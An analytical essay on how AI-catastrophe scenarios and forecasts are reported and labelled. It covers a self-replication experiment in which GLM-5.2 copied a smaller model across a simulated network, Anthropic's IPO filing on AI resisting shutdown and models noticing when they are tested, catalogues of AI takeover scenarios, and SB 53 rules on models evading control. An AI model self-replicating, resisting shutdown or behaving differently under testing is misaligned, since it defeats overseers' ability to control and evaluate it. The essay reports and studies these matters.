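At 0.39 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes about 13 minutes. No model spread from one TV box to another, and GLM-5.2 copied a smaller model instead of itself. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a Meta researcher quoted by Townhall, pointed out that the capable model ran on separate servers. A real outbreak would need a model small enough for household devices and capable enough to do what GLM-5.2 did. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

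The post therefore depends on a projection to connect the experiments. Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate. That level refers to performance in a simplified test, and the researchers said only that small replicators "may be possible soon after". They also forecast a future "awash with agents", some of them outside human control, but gave no date and labelled this "a prediction that goes beyond our experiments".

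Retellings often treated success in the simplified test as success in real homes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, kept the condition about the rate of improvement but said that small models would then "be able to autonomously replicate" by the end of 2026. The Chinese headline said tests had shown AI copying itself into smart appliances, though neither experiment had shown this. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* used the word "imminent", which the researchers had not used. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* said below its headline that broad autonomous spread was not imminent. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* did not say until its second-last paragraph that no AI system had spread across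 real household devices.

Anthropic contributed to this. The summary it supplied for links to the post says that small models "may be only months away" from spreading across cheap devices. It adds "only" to the researchers' wording and omits the simplified test and the assumption about progress. The full post was more careful, and NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quoted its statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

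Some critics went too far in the other direction. Townhall correctly separated the experiments, but it also concluded that AI remains firmly within human control, which neither experiment tested. It said it didn't want the study to become an argument for sweeping regulation. Shwartz Ziv works for one of Anthropic's competitors, though his description of the experiments agrees with other accounts.

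The evidence from this case is mixed on the charge against developers. The experiments used other developers' models, which anyone can download, and fear of such models could help a company that sells access to its own. But the remedies that NDTV quotes from the post are better default passwords and quarantines for infected homes, neither of which obviously benefits Anthropic. Amodei's 2024 remark about models surviving "in the wild" also shows that the company was interested in the subject before it planned to sell shares.

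### What a company must tell investors

That plan also gave Anthropic a legal reason to describe catastrophes. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The notice gave no price and said it was not an offer to sell shares, because American law restricts how a company can publicise an offering in advance.

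The later public filing ran to 335 pages, including 93 pages of risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX had used 38 pages for its risk factors. Anthropic's list included losing staff and new regulations, but also AI systems that resist shutdown and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, a professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks.

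The law makes it safer for companies to list many risks. They must describe the material factors that make their shares risky. If a registration statement leaves out a material fact it should have included, buyers can sue under the Securities Act of 1933, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. No rule requires companies to state how likely each risk is. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, also discourage companies from softening a risk factor with reassuring language.

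Suppose it costs $10,000 to add a risk to the list, and leaving it out would cost $1 billion in damages if the harm occurred. It then pays to list any harm with a chance above

$10,000 / $1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

A reader who finds the harm in the list learns only that the company thinks the harm's probability might exceed some very low threshold. The real costs of a lawsuit and of adding a paragraph are harder to estimate, but the threshold will be low whenever the lawsuit would cost far more.

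The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" that protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for new products. It applies if the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make results differ, or if the person suing can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. But Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so the Act did not cover the predictions in Anthropic's prospectus.

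A company going public cannot use the safe harbour, but it can still use "bespeaks caution", an older rule that courts developed. Under this rule, a specific warning can prevent a prediction from misleading a reasonable investor. Anthropic told investors that AI could bring leaps in curing diseases, and it had more reason to add warnings to such hopes because it lacked the safe harbour. Neither protection covers false statements about present facts. A company can also mislead investors by writing that something "could" happen when it already has.

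Some coverage treated the list as a confession. CBS News wrote that Anthropic "admits" and "concedes" various dangers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* put "AI-Led Extinction" in its headline, although its text reported only that AI could pose existential risks if people developed or deployed it irresponsibly. People usually believe an admission because it harms the person making it, but that reason doesn't apply to a risk factor, which protects the company that writes it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explained the legal duty in its first sentence and kept more of the conditions in its quotations.

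Fear of lawsuits doesn't fully explain the mention of existential risk, since human extinction would leave no one to sue. Anthropic may have included it because its executives had said similar things in public, and leaving it out would have looked inconsistent. It may also believe the risk is real. The Hindustan Times cited a Reuters report that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. The unusual wording is some evidence of what Anthropic takes seriously, but it doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

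Anthropic's statements about the present tell readers more than its statements about what could happen, which commit it to very little. Anthropic wrote that models may notice when it is testing them, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. It also said that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors can hold Anthropic to all of these claims.

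### A forecast when right, a scenario when wrong

Companies have a legal reason to be careful about predictions in a prospectus. Elsewhere, authors can claim credit for a forecast if events match their story, and say it was only a scenario if they don't. Suppose ten authors each set the arrival of AGI in a different year from 2027 to 2036, and it arrives in one of those years. One author will seem to have predicted the date, and the other nine can say they were exploring possibilities, even if all ten chose their year at random.

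The AI Futures Project left itself open to this accusation by describing *AI 2027* as "one of many possible futures" while also aiming for predictive accuracy. But the accusation would need evidence that the project changed its description to suit events. Its footnote about later medians dates from the launch, and it published the grade of 65% itself, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid being wrong.

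Critics can do the same thing in reverse, counting a scenario as a failed forecast if events are slower and as a lucky guess or an obvious extension of trends if events match it. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI hype, compares *AI 2027* to fan fiction and calls it a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers. Both could be true, but a critic who takes that view can't later score the story as a failed prediction without explaining what it predicted. Shwartz Ziv's verdict on AI worms, "not yet", was fair in October 2026, but a sceptic who only ever says "not yet" can't be wrong either.

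Critics and supporters could each choose the version of Amodei's 2024 remark that suits them. Futurism's headline reduced his range of 2025 to 2028 to "by next year", so a critic could have declared him wrong at the end of 2025, before the range had ended. A supporter could say that GLM-5.2 proved him right in October 2026, but it copied a different model across a simulated network with an open port, which doesn't settle whether he was right.

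### Scenarios that change the outcome

Scoring becomes harder still if publishing a scenario affects what happens. Göke and colleagues argue that an energy scenario can influence governments and investors even if it's inaccurate, as long as they find it credible. The International Energy Agency underestimated new solar installations for years. If higher projections would have encouraged more investment, the low ones held solar back and came partly true because people believed them. The effect can't have been overwhelming, since solar still grew faster than the agency projected.

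A scenario about an AI race could work in a similar way. If two governments each read that the other will race, each has more reason to race. Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* argues more broadly that writing of this kind, such as *AI 2027*, treats a radical transformation as settled and interprets the present only as a path towards it. The AI Futures Project wrote two endings and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But superhuman AI arrives in both endings, so having two does little to help a reader who wants to know whether it has to arrive at all.

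A warning can also prevent what it describes. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a large AI worm outbreak next year if nobody expects one, and a 20% chance if everybody is certain of one and secures their devices. If the chance falls steadily as the public's estimate q rises, then

P(outbreak) = 0.6 − 0.4q

A forecaster who works out the 60% chance of an outbreak, publishes it and convinces everyone lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 36%, which makes the forecast wrong. The only forecast that stays accurate once everyone believes it is 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%, because believing it lowers the chance to that same number. A forecaster who wants a good score should publish 43%, but one who wants to prevent the outbreak might prefer to exaggerate.

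Göke and colleagues add that influential forecasts aren't always self-fulfilling. An optimistic forecast just before an unexpected recession might even deepen it. The direction of the effect depends on what people do when they believe the forecast, and different people may do opposite things. A post about household devices might lead a manufacturer to close an open port and a criminal to look for one.

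Authors whose disasters don't happen can always say that their warning worked. To support this, they need to show that people changed their behavior and that the change made a difference. Such evidence exists for an earlier outbreak, that of Mirai, a program that took over smart devices. NDTV reports that 92% of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected homes, compared with 74% when customers received no notification.

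## Labels, provenance and disclosure, and whether they work

Scenario authors can choose what to print on their work, but not who reads it or which editors cut it. The practices below guard against different misreadings. Researchers have tested cautious wording in experiments, but most of the evidence on the other practices comes from individual cases.

| Practice | How it works | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
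|---|---|---|---|
| A label in the title | Puts the condition where people who share or summarise the text will copy it | Headlines and extracts that drop the condition | Health-news trials suggest that cautious headlines often survive |
| A stated probability | Tells readers how likely the author thinks the outcome is | Readers who infer a probability from vivid detail, or from publication itself | The number travels well, but its date and conditions often don't |
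| Several scenarios published together | Shows that the author considers other outcomes possible | Readers who treat one storyline as the expected one | Weak: climate researchers published four pathways, and many readers adopted the highest |
| The assumption printed beside every number | Makes it harder to copy the number alone | A conditional probability quoted as an overall one | Some journalists still copy the number alone |
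| Owner, date, version and purpose on every page | Gives a loose page its own context | Misattribution, and old pages taken for current ones | Leaks in which these details were in dispute |
| Publishing the full document after a leak | Lets anyone check the extract | Selective leaking | Settles the wording, but usually late |

### Caveats in press releases

Press officers often assume that cautious wording will reduce coverage. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this in a randomised trial with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent in draft press releases on health research just before release, and the team randomly assigned each one a type of edit. For some, the team suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, so that a release about a study showing only a correlation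 would say that wine "may increase" the risk of cancer. For others, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some drafts got both suggestions, and the rest got an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The offices could refuse the suggestions.

The trial covered 312 press releases and the 2,257 news stories that followed. The table compares the releases by what the team suggested and by what they contained when the office issued them.

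| Outcome | Change suggested / not suggested | Release contained it / did not |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim of the story matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Story said whether the study could show cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |
| Release got news coverage, by whether it had the cause-and-effect sentence | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

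The first comparison keeps the randomisation, so it is better evidence of cause. Its only statistically significant difference in news content was in headlines, and that came mainly from releases for which the team had suggested both changes. The second comparison shows larger differences, but offices that write carefully may also differ in other ways.

The randomised comparison was weak because the groups ended up so similar. Many offices already wrote cautiously, and others rejected the suggestions. The cause-and-effect sentence appeared in 40% of releases where the team had suggested one and 17% elsewhere, a gap of 23 percentage points. If including the sentence raises the share of stories that mention the point by 20 percentage points, the expected difference is 0.23 × 20, or about 4.6 points. The observed difference was five points. This rough check doesn't reproduce the percentages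 themselves, and chance could also explain a difference of that size, but the result is consistent with journalists copying the sentence because it was there.

The results for observational studies are the most useful to scenario authors, because in those studies the accurate wording was also the cautious one. When the press release had a cautious headline, 56% of news headlines were cautious too, compared with 23% otherwise. A caveat in a separate sentence appeared in only about 20% of the stories. An author who wants news stories to keep a condition should therefore build it into the claim, as in "If governments do nothing, 510,000 people could die", as well as explaining it in a paragraph on method.

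Caveats in press releases showed no consistent link with news coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of releases from science and medical journals, found that 63% of releases with a caveat about causes got coverage, against 47% of those without. For caveats about advice to readers, the difference was reversed, with coverage for 48% of releases with a caveat and 56% of those without.

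Readers seem to tolerate caveats as well. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments in which people read news reports with and without caveats, such as a line saying that further research was needed to validate the results. In the first three, people judged the researchers more cautious when the report had a caveat, but found it just as interesting and as easy to understand. This doesn't show that caveats would make readers of a scenario think it less probable, since someone can think an author cautious and still expect the disaster.

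Researchers who analysed more than two million Twitter messages about scientific findings found that people shared the more uncertain ones less often, and an experiment gave the same result. A careful version of a scenario could therefore reach fewer people than a careless one, even if its readers find it no duller.

Press offices can change their habits. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the participating offices' releases on observational studies had an explicit caveat about causes. During the trial, more than 30% of their drafts had one before the team had suggested any changes. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) also reported a decline in overstatement, in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. An AI company could make the same change to the summaries of its own scenarios.

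### Conditions and dates

Some conditions give readers very little information. In September 2026 Axios ran the headline *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (Scribner, 2026). The headline is clearly not a prediction, which is an improvement on many others. But the worst fear is that AI will kill everyone, so the condition is nearly the same as the outcome. Readers could check a condition such as "if companies release AI systems without testing them", and a government could prevent it.

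Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* argues that stock phrases in science journalism, such as "a single study showed", can still make findings sound too certain because they don't explain what the scientists are unsure about. The label "This is a scenario, not a prediction" has the same weakness. The Citrini essay opened with almost those words, and readers still had to work out which of its assumptions mattered.

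A probability is more informative than a label, but it needs a date. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), a critique of such numbers, correctly quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction "within the next decade", but then describes it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". Hubinger wrote in September 2026. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over the following ten years, only about 4.3% falls before the end of 2030, so the paraphrase more than doubles the risk his estimate implies for that period.

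Her main objection was that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, offers some support for this. It says that scenarios have become more sophisticated, but methods for giving them probabilities or comparing their importance remain limited. A stated probability is often just a considered personal judgement. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways and assumptions behind figures that look precise. An author can help by printing the reasoning with the number, and by saying so when there is little reasoning behind it.

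In a report on the misuse of advanced AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk rated how likely each scenario would be if a stated baseline held, and separately rated how bad the result would be. It then added an example story, which it called speculative. Separate ratings matter because a reader who sees one alarming score can't tell whether the authors consider an event likely, severe or both.

### A worst case called "business as usual"

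Climate research has the best-studied case of a label that failed. Around 2010, researchers agreed on four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which are possible paths for the amount of greenhouse gas in the air up to 2100. This let climate modellers everywhere run the same four pathways and compare results. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and RCP8.5 was the highest.

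Keywan Riahi and colleagues developed RCP8.5 by assuming a population of about 12 billion by 2100, slow income growth, modest improvements in energy efficiency, much more coal use and no climate policy. They meant it to represent the high end of published scenarios without climate policy, at about the 90th percentile. Nobody attached a probability to any of the four RCPs.

"Business as usual" was a technical term in this field for a scenario with no new climate policy. Riahi and colleagues used it, with qualifications, in their own 2011 paper. In ordinary English the phrase means that things will go on as they are, which sounds like a forecast. Researchers who wanted to show what policy could achieve often compared RCP8.5 with one of the low-emissions pathways, because that gave the clearest contrast. Their papers labelled the RCP8.5 line "business as usual" and the lower line as the result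 of climate policy, and many news reports then presented the RCP8.5 line as the world's current course.

Readers who took the label at face value missed that RCP8.5 assumed both that governments would adopt no climate policy and that population and coal use would follow an unusually high path, even for a world without such policy. Someone in 2011 who was certain that governments would do nothing should still have treated RCP8.5 as a high case.

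In a 2020 comment in Nature, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, as the likely outcome. The scenario led to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, whereas they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C. It generally required a fivefold rise in coal use, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They also worried that exaggerating the likely damage would make cutting emissions look hopeless. They still saw a use for RCP8.5 in studying extreme risks, provided researchers called it an unlikely worst case.

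Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still the best match for total emissions to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on high emissions from changes in land use, and that energy agencies' projections for fossil fuels were well below RCP8.5. Even a good match up to 2020 would not have shown much about 2100, since the pathways differ most in the later decades.

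A better defence of using RCP8.5 doesn't depend on high human emissions. Scientists studying how ice sheets or forests respond to heat may choose an extreme case because the effect is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Warming could also release more carbon from soils than models project, so that moderate human emissions lead to high greenhouse gas concentrations. These are good reasons to run RCP8.5 in a model, but they don't justify calling it "business as usual".

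The newest scenarios, which Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed for the next round of international climate modelling, have plainer names, such as High, Medium and Low. The top scenario has lower emissions than the previous round's successor to RCP8.5. The designers judged that emissions as high as the successor's had become implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent trends. That judgement reflects what people know now and doesn't prove that the original authors were wrong to include such a case, which is partly why a scenario needs a date.

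"High" also indicates only a scenario's position relative to the others in the set. A journalist can still write that the world is heading for that scenario, but the name no longer helps suggest it.

### The same name for AI risks

Some AI researchers have adopted "business as usual", the phrase that caused the trouble. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, reports how 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk under two assumptions. "Business as usual" meant that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks, while "pragmatic mitigations" meant that they would take reasonable, cost-effective steps.

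The press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), stated the assumption behind each result. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Readers need both results to see how much the experts think the mitigations would help.

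The news coverage sometimes left out the assumption behind the numbers. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reported a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities without saying that the figure assumed no additional measures, even though the press release stated this beside the numbers. Putting the assumption inside the claim, as "21.5% if nobody adds safeguards", might have worked better, and would have avoided a phrase that many people take to mean "what will probably happen".

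The press release also warned readers not to add the risks together. The top five risks listed by NDTV Profit were 21.5%, 21%, 18%, 16.6% and 12.8%, which add up to 89.9%. That sum would be the chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two could happen together. If every catastrophe on the list were also one of dangerous capabilities, that chance would be 21.5%. The sum is too high because a cyberattack by a highly capable AI could count under several headings at once.

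### What a signed file can prove

Every page should state the document's owner, date, version and purpose, because pages can get separated from the rest. A journalist who receives only page nine can then ask whether a newer version exists and what the document was written to do. Such a line might have shortened the argument over Yellowhammer's heading, and a larger date on the October 2020 slides would have shown viewers that the chart was three weeks old.

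Anyone can retype a page and change the line, however. Content credentials address this problem. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The process works roughly as follows:

1. A camera, program or publisher records statements about a file, such as when and with what tool someone made it, and which edits followed.
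2. Software computes a hash, a short string of characters that in practice changes if anyone alters the content.
3. The signer uses a secret key to sign the statements and the hash together. A certificate links the key to a company, product or person.
4. A reader's software computes the hash again and checks the signature and certificate. If the content no longer matches, the check fails.

A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key signed its statements about the content, and that neither the statements nor the content has changed since. With a time stamp from an independent service, it also shows that the file existed by a certain date. If later editors sign too, readers can follow the recorded edits.

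A valid signature proves only where a file came from. It doesn't show whether the statements in the file are true or what the authors believed. The Royal Aeronautical Society could have signed its report of a drone test that never took place, and the signature would have been valid. A ministry signs its worst case and its central forecast in the same way, so readers can't use the signature to tell which one the ministry expects.

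An author could include "planning exercise, not a forecast" among the signed statements. This would prove that the author described the text that way before the events, which would make it harder to call the text a forecast if it comes true and a scenario if it doesn't. The signature wouldn't show whether the author believed the description.

A missing credential is little evidence for or against a file's authenticity, because many websites strip the data when users upload a file, and screenshots and retellings don't carry it. The standard allows for invisible watermarks that can reconnect a copied image to its record, but a sentence in a newspaper article has no such watermark. Most of the errors in retellings of AI scenarios were in sentences like that, so signed files would help mainly with leaks and forgeries.

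After a leak, an organisation can publish the whole document. Readers can then check the leaked extract against the conditions attached to it, and officials no longer have to describe a text that nobody else can read. But the Yellowhammer paper came out more than three weeks after the leak, under a different heading, which started a new dispute. It would be better to publish the exact version that leaked, along with its covering notes, and put any explanation in a separate document. If the organisation must withhold a passage, it can mark the gap and give the reason.

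### Ninety-five scenarios

In November 2026, news sites reported that researchers had catalogued 95 scenarios for an AI catastrophe. According to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, the team screened 3,184 documents and kept 58 that described at least one complete path to human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation or a lasting dystopia. They sorted the scenarios into eight families and set out a sequence of events for each, so that experts could judge every step separately.

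The work appears to be part of a project described in *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. РБК-Україна names Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, who also worked on the survey of 272 experts, as a co-author. The project page describes a systematic review of "threat models" (accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe) as a first step towards agreement among researchers. The team drew its first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and asked experts to suggest others.

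The authors warn that the number of scenarios in a family doesn't indicate its likelihood. A count shows how often people have written about a path in enough detail to qualify, which depends partly on what interests writers on the Alignment Forum. It also depends on how finely someone divides a story. Suppose twenty versions of a takeover by a single AI system each have a 0.1% chance, while one scenario of gradual dependence on AI has a 5% chance. The takeover family has twenty times as many scenarios, but its total probability is only 2%.

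The news reports are another reason not to rely on the counts. They put 60 scenarios in a group about AI gradually taking control of the future, one in a group about power in the hands of a few people, and three in a group about AI making people more destructive, which adds up to 64 rather than 95. The group with one scenario also contains two families, totalitarian rule and extreme inequality, so one family would have to be empty. A reporter or the writer of an earlier summary probably made an error. A second article, *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, repeats the 60 and the one, and has "full list of risks" in its title, though the authors had said their list was incomplete.

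Anyone who wants to know how likely different scenarios are has to ask for estimates. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% between five scenarios and "other". On the whole, the 75 who replied rated the five about equally likely. Unlike the catalogue's counts, their answers compare the likelihoods of the scenarios, but they don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

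Three other collections could each appear in the news as a list of AI dangers, but only one makes a forecast. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists 13 categories from the academic literature and states that it did not assess whether any of the risks was plausible. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, present ways in which AI could kill nearly everyone as "possibilities that we can work to avoid", and say they hope to build public support for prevention. The forecast is in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026), which uses a taxonomy to produce rough estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity.

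### Five futures and a review

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations built from its nine yes-or-no questions. The scenarios are placed on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how far a few developers dominate it. Each story follows a list of its assumptions. Those for "The Plateau" include sharply diminishing returns from larger models, AI agents that struggle with long tasks, slow adoption by businesses and private funding that dries up.

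The story then splits into two endings. In one, a leading company's enormous training run disappoints, investors pull out, and AI becomes an ordinary, widely available tool by 2029. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. Because the endings share an opening, a reader can see which event makes the difference, so the pair is more informative than unrelated hopeful and frightening stories.

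The main companies in the stories are invented, with names such as FrontierAI and OmniAI, so nobody can mistake an extract for news about a real firm's shares, as a reader of the Citrini essay might. A link to the full study appears throughout, but it doesn't give the date or explain the purpose. The stories are also in the present tense, so a page on which governments "hastily pass" laws against publishing powerful models would read as a confident prediction if someone posted it alone. Readers have to go to the full study to learn how the team chose the stories.

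The first recommendation in the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, published in April 2026, is to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date, and to concentrate on serious scenarios that existing plans cover poorly. This protects officials against false precision, but to decide how much to spend on each scenario, they still need to estimate its probability as well as its harm.

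The review also recommends agreeing in advance on events that would make planners reconsider, such as an AI system independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Planners can then use a scenario without having to believe it, because they turn to the plan for faster progress only if the event happens and don't commit themselves to a date.

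Sarma and colleagues want independent experts to attack the main assumptions of influential models of AI progress, show how much the results change when the inputs do, and compare predictions with events. They think forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also report that the framing of a question can shift expert estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of AGI stays the same. A survey that prints its definition but not its exact question therefore leaves out information readers need to interpret its results.

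The review is a good example of disclosing a text's origins, since it names the three language models involved and describes what the human researchers did. This disclosure lets readers see how the text was produced, as a signed file would, but they still have to judge whether it is right.

### What California requires

All of these practices are voluntary, but some AI developers also have a legal duty to publish information about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million.

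The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition is far narrower than what most scenarios mean by "catastrophe", and it excludes an economic collapse like the one in the Citrini essay.

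Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce that risk, how they use outside assessors and how they handle the risk from models they use only internally. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any material change. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see those summaries.

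The law doesn't require developers to give a probability or to publish planning exercises, so a rehearsal of how voters would react to a disaster could probably stay private. But readers learn more from assessments and results than from the risk factors in a share prospectus.

A developer may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule for partial publication is better than the one most governments follow after a leak, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

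SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

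The wording covers exaggeration as well as reassurance. A company that privately put a risk at 1% and told the public it was 30% could be in as much trouble as one that did the reverse. A clearly labelled scenario would be much harder to challenge because it contains no probability that could be false. A regulator would have to show that the presentation as a whole misled people, and the company could answer that it had acted in good faith and published its assumptions.
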